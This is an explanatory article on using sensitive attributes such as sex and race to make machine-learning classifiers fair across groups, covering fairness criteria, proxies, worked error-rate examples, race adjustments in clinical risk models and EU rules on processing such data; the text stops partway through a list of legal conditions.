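# Using sensitive attributes in training to make machine-learning models fair across demographic groups

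## Groups, error rates and the places where a model can use a sensitive attribute

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes. The resulting model can do well on average and still make far more mistakes about women than about men, or about one ethnic group than another. Attribute-aware training methods measure and control such differences using sensitive attributes, which are recorded characteristics such as a person's sex, race or age band. These methods can use the attribute in the quantity that training minimises, as one of the inputs from which the model predicts, or in both places. Deleting the attribute from the data often changes little, because other facts about a person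 tend to reveal it.

### From past cases to a decision

Each record in the training data gives one person's features X (such as income, past payments or the pixels of an image), outcome Y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and group A. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn X into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function measures the error in each score. Under squared loss, a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the person turns out positive and 0.81 if not. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the average loss over all the records. This is called empirical risk minimisation. It can also be called pooled training, because it averages the loss over everyone regardless of group.

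With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises squared loss is the true share of positives among people with features X, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. The model then labels everyone who scores above a threshold positive. If a false positive is as harmful as a false negative, the best threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as harmful, the best threshold is 0.8.

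Ŷ is the label the model assigns, and Y is the true outcome. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of truly positive people whom the model labels positive. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of truly negative people whom it labels positive. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Whether a positive label is favorable depends on the task. Applicants want one from a hiring model, but borrowers do not want one from a model that predicts loan default, where a false positive is a borrower who would repay but is predicted to default.

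### Why average loss can neglect a small group

The average loss over everyone is also a weighted sum of the groups' own average losses, and each weight is the group's share of the records:

L = Σₐ (nₐ / n) Lₐ

Here nₐ is the number of records from group a, n is the total number of records and Lₐ is the average loss in that group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, is a sum of the groups' gradients with the same weights. When a group supplies 5% of the records, a change that raises its error rate by 10 percentage points still lowers the overall error rate if it cuts the error rate of the other 95% by more than about 0.53 points.

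*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme toy problem in which a model must pick one number for all users. The right number is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the right number. If the groups are equal in size, the choice that minimizes average loss is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the first group has 90% of the users, the best choice is 0.8, which gives each person in the large group a loss of 0.04 and each person in the small group a loss of 3.24. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, the best choice is exactly the larger group's number, however small its majority.

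Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in the automatic marking of a Californian school science test. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. For five test questions, the researchers trained a language model on 1% of the available training answers. Its marks widened the existing gap in top scores between English learners and other pupils by 3.4% to 9.0%. The cause of the widening is less certain, because when the researchers added 20 more genuine top-scoring answers by English learners, the average widening shrank on three questions but hardly changed on the other two.

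Other evidence suggests that underrepresentation alone often does little harm. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed all of the disadvantaged group from the training data for eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. The gap in true positive rates grew by a statistically significant amount in only two. It rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in Adult, an income-prediction dataset, and from 0.01 to 0.06 for sex in a set of chest X-rays. Wrong labels did more damage. Relabelling only a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative raised the same two gaps to 0.21 and 0.09.

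The two findings are compatible because a group's weight matters only when reducing one group's loss increases another's. If the same parameters are best for both groups, every weighting leads to them, and a small group gets a good model even when training mostly fits the large one.

### Four uses of the attribute

A developer who holds A can use it at four points.

| Use | What the group record affects | Does each new prediction need it? |
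|---|---|---|
| Attribute as input | The score the model computes | Yes |
| Training-only use | The parameters that training settles on | No |
| Post-processing | The scores or thresholds of a finished model | Usually |
| Evaluation only | The results table, broken down by group | No |

When A is an input, the model computes its score from both X and A, so it can apply a different rule to each group. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because training on pooled data uses A in whatever way lowers the average loss.

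Training-only use puts A into the objective instead. The developer computes losses or rates separately for each group, builds a group-conditional objective from them, and trains a model that takes only X as input. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that keep the differences between groups within a chosen limit. The algorithm needs A for every training record but not after training, unless X itself includes A, which the paper allows. A lender could train this way on past customers whose sex it knows and never ask new applicants for theirs. But a live system without group records is hard to check for fairness, as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) points out.

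Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its scores are used, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. Applying the right threshold requires knowing the person's group. If the group is unknown, a second model can predict it from X, but *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) notes that the fairness of the result then also depends on how accurate those predictions are.

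The most limited use of A is in evaluation. The developer trains the model without A, then matches its predictions to group records and counts the errors in each group. This finds differences between groups but does not reduce them.

Attribute-aware training covers the first two rows of the table, but many papers use "attribute-aware" more narrowly. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the term means that A is available at both training and prediction, and "attribute-blind" means that A is available only at training. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* makes the same distinction. A model that such a paper calls blind may therefore have used everyone's race or sex in training.

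The mathematics in Song and colleagues' paper makes the practical difference clear. Take two groups, A = 1 and A = 0, and a penalty of strength λ on the difference in how often the model labels each group positive. The best model without A at prediction time labels a person positive when

P(Y = 1 | X) > t + λ (P(A = 1 | X) − c)

where t is the ordinary threshold and c a constant. Each person's threshold moves according to how likely their features make it that they belong to group 1. Give the model A, and that probability becomes a plain 1 or 0, so everybody in a group has the same threshold. (The chance of a positive outcome then takes A into account too.) Without A, a woman whose records look like a typical man's gets something close to the men's threshold.

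### Proxies, and why deleting the attribute is not enough

That formula works only because features carry information about groups. A feature that does is called a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lending company Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as everyday examples from credit. A set of features can also be a proxy, even if each one reveals little by itself. Suppose two equally large groups differ on average by a quarter of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent, normally distributed features. The best guess of a person's group is right 55% of the time using one feature and 89% of the time using all 100.

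Ceccon and colleagues trained a model on real datasets to predict the sensitive attribute from everything else. They reported its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a dataset for predicting employment. The strength of proxies therefore has to be measured case by case. Sharma adds that an average can miss them. If a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for a few members of a group and "no" for every non-member, it is a weak predictor of membership overall, but a flexible model can use it to single out those few members with certainty.

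With strong proxies for the sensitive attribute A, a model trained without A can compute nearly the same function as one trained with it. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, simulates a milder case with 5,000 people in two groups, where 50% and 60% have positive outcomes. The groups' average scores differ by 10.5 points when the model receives A and by 14.7 points when it receives only a proxy. The gap therefore persists without A, but the increase can't be attributed to removing A alone, because the second model also lacks the simulation's main legitimate predictor.

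Deleting the sensitive attribute would not bring equal treatment even if there were no proxies for it. Imagine two equally large groups with base rates of 48% and 24%, and features that carry no information about group or outcome. Without the attribute, the best available score is 0.36 for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

### The criteria

Researchers have defined "no unfair difference between groups" in several precise ways. In the formulas, R is the score and a is any group.

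- Demographic parity: the model labels the same share of every group positive. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is equal for all a.
- Equal opportunity: every group has the same true positive rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is equal for all a.
- Equalized odds: every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is equal for all a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity: among people with a positive label, the share who are truly positive is the same in every group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is equal for all a.
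- Calibration within groups: among members of a group who receive score s, a fraction s are truly positive. P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s for all s and a.
- Multicalibration: the same condition for a whole collection of groups that may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. P(Y = 1 | R = s, person in G) = s for all s and every group G in the collection.
- Worst-group performance: the accuracy or loss of the group where the model does worst, for example maxₐ Lₐ. It asks for no equality, only that the worst figure be as good as possible.

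In practice, developers accept approximate equality and track a difference or ratio between groups. For example, the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, which Agarwal and colleagues quote, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. When base rates differ between groups, a model that makes errors generally cannot satisfy all the equalities at once.

### A worked example

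Two groups have 1,000 people each. A model gives every person a score of 0.9, 0.4 or 0.1, and the scores are calibrated within both groups, so 90%, 40% and 10% of the people at those scores are truly positive.

| Score | Group 1: people | Group 1: truly positive | Group 2: people | Group 2: truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 700 | 70 |
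| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 1,000 | 240 |

The base rates are 48% in group 1 and 24% in group 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model labels only the people who score 0.9 as positive. In group 1 it labels 400 people positive, of whom 360 are truly positive and 40 are not. It misses the other 120 positives and correctly rejects 480 of the 520 negatives. In group 2 it labels 100 people positive, 90 of them correctly, misses 150 positives and correctly rejects 750 of the 760 negatives.

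| At a threshold of 0.5 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Positive labels that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Accuracy is 84% in both groups, so neither overall nor worst-group accuracy reveals a problem. Predictive parity also holds. But if the predicted label decides who gets a loan or a place on a course, a deserving member of group 2 is half as likely to get one as a deserving member of group 1. This violates equal opportunity, and therefore equalized odds. Demographic parity fails too, because group 2's selection rate is a quarter of group 1's. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but three quarters of group 1's positives have a score of 0.9, while most of group 2's positives have scores that don't distinguish them from negatives.

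Predictive parity holds in this table partly because only one score value lies above the 0.5 threshold. Calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity at every threshold, although the Stanford chapter states that it does. At a threshold of 0.3, the model labels 600 people positive in group 1, 440 of them correctly (73%), and 300 in group 2, 170 of them correctly (57%). The percentages differ because the groups have different proportions of 0.9 and 0.4 scores above the threshold.

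Real data can show the same pattern less neatly. The Stanford chapter analyzes 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose chance of reoffending had been rated by a commercial risk score called COMPAS. Among those rated medium or high, similar shares were arrested again within two years: 65% of Black defendants and 59.5% of white defendants. But the true positive rate was 71.5% for Black defendants and 50.4% for white defendants, and the false positive rates were 42.3% and 22.0%. A positive label counts against the defendant here, so Black defendants bear more of the wrongful labels.

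## Deciding whether the model should receive the attribute as an input

In theory, a developer can narrow the gap between two groups' selection rates with the least loss of accuracy by giving the finished model the sensitive attribute A. But in practice, models that receive A sometimes make more mistakes about a group than models that don't. Whether to give a model A is most disputed in medicine, where many formulas for estimating risk use the patient's race.

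### The most accurate rule has a threshold for each group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, consider a developer who wants the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap between two groups' selection rates (the shares labelled positive) within a chosen limit. They prove that the best rule labels a person positive when

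P(Y = 1 | X, A) ≥ t(A)

where t(A) is a threshold that depends only on the person's group. The result also covers limits on the ratio of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, though the thresholds then differ.

The proof is short. Write p for P(Y = 1 | X, A), and let d be 1 if the rule labels a person positive and 0 if not. The expected accuracy of any rule is

accuracy = 1 − P(Y = 1) + 2 E[d (p − 0.5)]

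where E is the average over everyone. Only the last term depends on the rule, and each person labelled positive contributes p − 0.5 to it. Now fix the share of each group that the rule must select. The term is largest when the rule selects the people with the highest p in each group, and a threshold for each group does exactly that. So whichever pair of selection rates is best within the limit, two thresholds reach it.

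By the same reasoning, a rule that does not receive A can be less accurate. If it selects the same share of each group as the two thresholds do, but selects different people, then it selects some people with a lower p instead of an equal number with a higher p, which reduces its accuracy.

The worked example from the previous section shows how large the loss can be. A threshold of 0.5 selects 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, with 84% accuracy. Suppose the gap between the selection rates may be no more than 10 percentage points. Selecting a person who scores 0.4 loses 0.2 correct decisions on average, while rejecting a person who scores 0.9 loses 0.8. The change that loses the least accuracy is therefore to lower group 2's threshold to 0.3, which selects its 200 people at 0.4. The rates become 40% and 30%, and overall accuracy falls to 82%. A rule that uses only the score cannot set a separate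 threshold for group 2. Both groups have 200 people at 0.4, so selecting them all leaves the gap at 30 points. The most accurate score-only rule that meets the limit rejects two thirds of the people at 0.9 at random, in both groups, and its accuracy is 71%.

A developer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive label. This requirement only sets an upper limit on that group's threshold.

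The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true p for everyone, but a model trained on few members of a group may estimate p badly for that group. Lipton and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to some other criteria, including equal opportunity. The theorem also measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may reflect discrimination.

### What training-only methods do instead

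Training-only methods have to rely on proxies to close the gap. Lipton and colleagues first consider the case where X reveals the group exactly, so that A = g(X) for some function g. Any rule f(X, A) then makes the same decisions as f(X, g(X)), which doesn't formally receive A. A flexible enough training-only method will learn this second rule, because no other rule is as accurate. They think such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses A openly. They add that these methods give developers an incentive to collect features that reveal the group, even if those features don't help predict the outcome.

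Usually X reveals the group only in part, and the costs then fall on particular people. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women. Past hiring depended on experience alone, and a candidate with 10.2 years had an even chance. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so a cut-off at 10.2 years would hire about 14% of women and 53% of men. Women also had longer hair, with an average length of 17.5 against 7.8. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, but the text and figure show that this is a slip.)

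The researchers then applied a training-only method by Zafar and colleagues, which reduces the correlation between sex and the model's total score. The correlation is zero when both sexes have the same average total. Unless the model ignores experience, it can equalize the averages only by giving points for longer hair. If each unit of hair length counts as 0.62 years of experience, the average woman and the average man both total about 15.8. A rule that hires everyone with a total of at least 18 would then reject a woman with 12 years of experience and hair of length 5, who totals 15.1. It would hire a man with 9 years of experience and hair of length 15, who totals 18.3.

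Those weights are only an illustration, but the trained model behaved the same way. It brought women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's. It also rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. Separate thresholds for women and men would have selected the most experienced people of each sex.

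The same problem appeared in a milder form with real data. Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates. They introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% if accuracy could fall by up to 1% more. The training-only method also rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women.

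Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that the women who are disadvantaged tend to be those in the fields with the fewest women. Subfield is one of the method's proxies for gender, so the method favors applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women choose, over applicants in machine learning. This gives future applicants a reason to avoid the fields with the fewest women.

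The experiments compare thresholds with only one training-only algorithm, which relies on an approximation, so that algorithm may be responsible for some of the shortfall. On a set of 1,470 employee records, for instance, the algorithm raised the ratio of selection rates between married and other staff only from 65% to 69%, while thresholds reached parity at the same accuracy. But the theorem applies to every training-only method.

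### How adding the attribute can harm a group

The theorem describes a rule built on the true probabilities, but developers fit a model of limited flexibility to limited data. The resulting model can be worse for some groups than one that never used A. For example, in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two logistic regressions to screen for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. One model included sex and age band as inputs, and the other included neither. The table shows their errors on the training data.

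| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error fell, but it rose for women over 60 and men under 30. These increases amount to only about three women and one or two men. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, with rebalanced classes and errors measured on held-out patients, adding sex and age raised even the overall error by 1 percentage point.

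The cause lies in how the model uses the attributes. It adds one number to the score for being female and another for each age band, and gives every other feature the same weight for everyone. In statistical terms, each group has its own intercept but there are no interactions. Such a model can't represent a symptom that matters more in one group than in another. It can't even represent every pattern of group averages, as a toy example in the paper shows:

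- 24 young women, all negative
- 25 young men, all positive
- 25 older women, all positive
- 27 older men, all negative

Without group data, the best model labels everyone negative and makes 50 errors. With group data, the model can add c for everyone, s for women and a for young people, and label a person positive when the sum is above zero. It labels young men, older women and older men correctly if c + a > 0, c + s > 0 and c < 0. Adding the first two conditions gives c + a + s > −c, which is above zero, so the model must label young women positive. It then makes 24 errors, all on young women, for whom the first model made none. Training selects this model because it makes fewer errors in total. Adding a term for people who are both young and female would fix the problem.

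Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that no group loses on the training data if the model fits each group as well as a model aimed at that group alone would. This favors flexible models, but flexible models need many examples from every group. The paper also gives a sample size at which a group's gain on the training data is sure, with high probability, to carry over in some measure to new people:

n ≥ [4D log(2n/D + 1) + log(8/δ)] / ε²

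Here n is the number of people in the group, D measures the flexibility of the model, ε is the group's gain in training and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a linear model with nine features (D = 10), a gain of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, n is about 170,000. This is a worst-case guarantee and much smaller samples may be enough, but it shows why a training gain for a group of 50 is weak evidence that the group will gain on new data.

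### Testing whether each group gains

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call the fair use of a group attribute. Every group should do at least as well with the attribute as without it, and no group should do better if its members reported a different group. If people supply the attribute themselves, a group that fails either condition has a reason to withhold it or lie. Checking both takes only one extra model:

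1. Train the intended model with A. Train a second model of the same kind on the same data without A.
2. On held-out data, calculate each group's error under both models. The group's gain is its error without A minus its error with A.
3. For each group, run the first model again with A set to every other group in turn. If a false value gives a lower error than the true one, the second condition fails.
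4. Test whether each difference is larger than chance would produce. For error rates, McNemar's test is a good choice, because it looks only at the people about whom two sets of predictions disagree.
5. Correct for the number of tests. With m groups there are m tests of the first condition and m(m − 1) of the second, or m² in all. Six groups need 36 tests, so a Bonferroni correction replaces a significance level of 5% with 0.05/36, or about 0.14%.

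The direction of the test in step 4 needs care, because the paper's formula and its explanation disagree. The formula's null hypothesis is that the gain is zero or less, and its alternative is that the gain is above zero. Rejecting that null hypothesis is evidence that the group benefits. The text, however, treats rejection as evidence of harm. A test for harm needs the reverse: a null hypothesis that the gain is zero or more, and an alternative that it is below zero. Both tests have a use. A developer who must justify asking for sensitive information should test for a gain, while one checking an existing model should test for harm. (The paper also says that the Bonferroni correction controls the false discovery rate. It actually controls the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter.)

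When a group is small, failing to find harm is weak evidence that using the attribute is safe. For example, the model with A might make three more errors than the model without it on a held-out group of 123 people. Even if the two models disagree about only three people in the group, the one-sided p-value is 1/8, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Suriyakumar and colleagues report that in four of six clinical datasets, adding attributes in this simple way significantly raised the error of at least one group. The exact count is doubtful because their results for sleep apnea list significant reductions in error for all six groups, yet give the largest reduction for any group as 0.0%. In a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race cut the overall error by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and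 by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white. The error for the second group would have been 5.6 points lower if the model had received any other race for them.

When a group fails the test, the simplest remedy is to use the model trained without A for its members. Another option is to train a separate model for that group.

### Removing race from kidney equations

Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. They usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Black people have higher creatinine on average, and the standard US equation of 2009 multiplied their estimated GFR by 1.159. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the justification was a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and the higher estimates delayed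 diagnoses and access to transplants. American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimate falls to 20. The multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so that patient could not yet start.

In July 2020, two American kidney organizations set up a task force on whether equations that estimate kidney function should include race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt a new equation, published in 2021, which researchers had fitted without race. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that if the race multiplier is deleted from the old equation and the other coefficients are left alone, the equation underestimates Black adults' kidney function by more than the refitted one does.

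Refitting redistributed the error without removing it. The 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. Whether an underestimate helps or harms a patient depends on the decision, and for transplants it helps. From July 2022, US centers had to recalculate the waiting time of Black candidates, and *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports the results at one center. Of 274 eligible patients, 109 were credited with more waiting time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 gained none because the center lacked the old laboratory results it needed as proof.

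For drugs that the kidneys clear, a low estimate can mean a smaller dose or none. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues on 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Without the race term, 61% to 163% more patients would have been ineligible or had their dose adjusted, depending on the drug. The simulation deleted the term from the 2009 equation without refitting the equation, so it probably overstates the effect of the 2021 equation. For diabetes drugs, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that the 2021 equation made little difference to the dosing of 300 Black patients.

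Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine eases the conflict. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, and its level does not appear to depend on race. According to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, race-free equations that use both substances are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and other patients. But the cystatin C test costs more, and many places don't offer it.

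### Race in cancer prediction

Cancer models estimate a future risk, unlike kidney equations, which estimate something doctors can measure directly with some effort. Several large studies support keeping race as an input to cancer models. The usual argument is that people of different races have different risks even when their recorded features are the same, because of unequal access to care, unequal living conditions and other causes missing from the model. This argument doesn't depend on race itself causing cancer.

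Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used data on 931,186 women to test removing race and ethnicity from a model that helps to decide how often women should be screened. Among women screened annually, the model without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women developed, and 128% as many as Asian women developed. With race, predicted and observed numbers matched in every group. The exact match is little evidence of accuracy for new patients, because a regression with a term for each group reproduces group averages in the data used to fit it, but the errors without race are large.

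Including race also affects screening decisions. The model with race put 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer in its intermediate or high risk categories, compared with 47.5% for the model without race. But it would also lead to more extra screening for women who will stay healthy, because it put 58.5% of all Black women in those categories, compared with 24.1% without race. Including race hardly changed how well the model ranked women within each group, so it helped by correcting the level of predicted risk.

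Including race can also help when another input is less accurate for one racial group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of colorectal cancer raised the odds of developing the disease by 74% among white participants, but not at all among Black participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history and less likely to report one, although their cancer rate was higher. The likely explanation is that "no known family history" is often wrong for Black participants.

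A model without race must give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues added a term for Black race and an interaction between race and family history, the kind of term the sleep apnea model lacked. In the new model, a family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. The model also gave Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. Ranking barely improved, with the AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. As in the breast cancer study, the main gain was in calibration.

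Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, reach a similar conclusion from 4,230 patients in southern California, though their results are more mixed. They compared a model without race, a model with race and its interaction with cancer stage, a model with interactions between race and all other predictors, and separate models for each group. They measured calibration with a slope that should equal 1. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 without race, meaning predictions were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Adding race brought it to 1.09. The two most flexible approaches did worse, probably because some groups were too small to fit them well.

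The error rates are less favorable to including race as an input. Khor and colleagues labelled patients positive if their risk of recurrence within three years was above 5%.

| Group | False positive rate: without race | With race | False negative rate: without race | With race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.1% | 64.1% | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black | 65.0% | 74.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 70.0% | 75.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
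| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 64.4% | 81.9% | 10.0% | 1.6% |

Adding race reduced missed recurrences in the three minority groups but increased them among white patients. It also widened the largest gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which at this threshold counts a missed recurrence as heavily as 19 false positives. Adding race increased net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but reduced it for white patients and, slightly, for Black patients. They conclude that including race improved fairness on several measures. That is accurate, but a reader who cares most about false positives, or about net benefit for Black patients, could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

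### When better predictions do not mean better care

These cancer studies all predict a disease, but many hospital models predict a decision made by staff, so a more accurate model may only copy past practice more closely. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Staff had admitted 43% of white patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Adding race as an input left overall accuracy at 76.8%, but the true positive rate fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients, and rose slightly for white patients. In the validation data, the model with race missed about 730 more of the Black patients whom the hospital had admitted.

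A test of error rates alone would not have caught this. Accuracy for Black and Hispanic patients rose slightly because the model made fewer false positives. Whether the change is harmful depends on why staff admitted these patients less often, which can't be determined from the data. If the patients had milder problems, the model that uses race better predicts who needs to be admitted. If staff underestimated how ill the patients were, the model has learned to do the same.

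Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't fix a bad label either. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a well-known algorithm that measured patients' need for health care by how much they had used in the past. Black patients had used less care because they faced barriers to getting it, so the algorithm offered them less help than equally sick white patients.

Better predictions can also leave patients no better off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the risk is 2% or more. The 2018 version used race. The 2022 version replaced race with earlier infections and the length of the fever, which brought the true positive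 rates of Black and other children closer together. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and dropped it for seven.

Anderson and colleagues then combined the predictions with the costs of tests, treatment and missed infections. On a scale where higher is better, the average result for a child was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one, which is practically no difference. The gap between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. They call this reduction statistically insignificant (p = 0.44), but the standard deviation they give for it is only a third of its size, which would normally suggest a much smaller p-value. The claim that fairer predictions did not make outcomes fairer is therefore less secure than the finding about the average.

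### When each choice is supported

The case for giving the model A is strong if all of these conditions hold:

- The outcome is something like a confirmed cancer, recorded equally well in every group, and not a past decision about the person.
- A model without A is clearly miscalibrated for some group, and no feature that the developer could reasonably collect would correct it.
- Each group has enough data for the model to learn interactions as well as intercepts.
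- On held-out data, no group does worse with A than without it, on the measure that matters for the decision.
- The developer will know the group of each new person and may lawfully use it.

The case for leaving A out is strong when the outcome reflects how people treated each group in the past, because A then helps the model reproduce that treatment. The case is also strong when a direct measurement can replace A, as cystatin C does in estimating kidney function. If tests show that including A brings no gain for a group, its members do not benefit from disclosing it. The developer still needs A for evaluation, even if the model does not receive it.

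Training-only use makes sense when the developer must reduce a gap but can't use A for each new person. It lowers accuracy and makes decisions depend on how typical a person is of their group. Before release, the developer should list the people whose decisions changed and look for members of the disadvantaged group who lost a favorable decision. If proxies such as hair length or subfield explain those losses, removing them from X may protect those people, but it also gives the method less information for closing the gap.

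## Obtaining group data, and what the law allows

Every use of the sensitive attribute A, even evaluation, requires some record of who belongs to which group, and many developers have none. The main legal obstacle in the European Union is data protection law, which limits who may collect and keep such records, while in the United States it is discrimination law, which limits how developers may use them. Developers who cannot ask people which group they belong to often estimate it, and errors in the estimates can distort both the measured gap between groups and the attempt to close it.

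### The European exception for correcting bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these as race or ethnicity, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, political, religious and philosophical views, trade union membership, and biometric data that identifies a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer who wants to compare women with men, or older people with younger ones, needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

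Guessing a person's ethnicity probably doesn't avoid the EU's prohibition on processing special-category data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some public officials to publish declarations of interests. It held that a partner's name can count as special-category data because it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, guessing someone's ethnicity from their surname needs the same justification as asking them directly.

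The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work. High-risk systems include many of those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council widened the exception. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July and in force since 27 July, deleted the old provision and inserted Article 4a, which gives two permissions:

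- Providers of high-risk systems may process special-category data as far as "strictly necessary" to meet their duty to find and correct bias.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may do so as far as strictly necessary to find and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They have no duty to look for such biases.

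Both permissions depend on the same six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organization applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorized people, bound to confidentiality, have access, and the organization documents that access.
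4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
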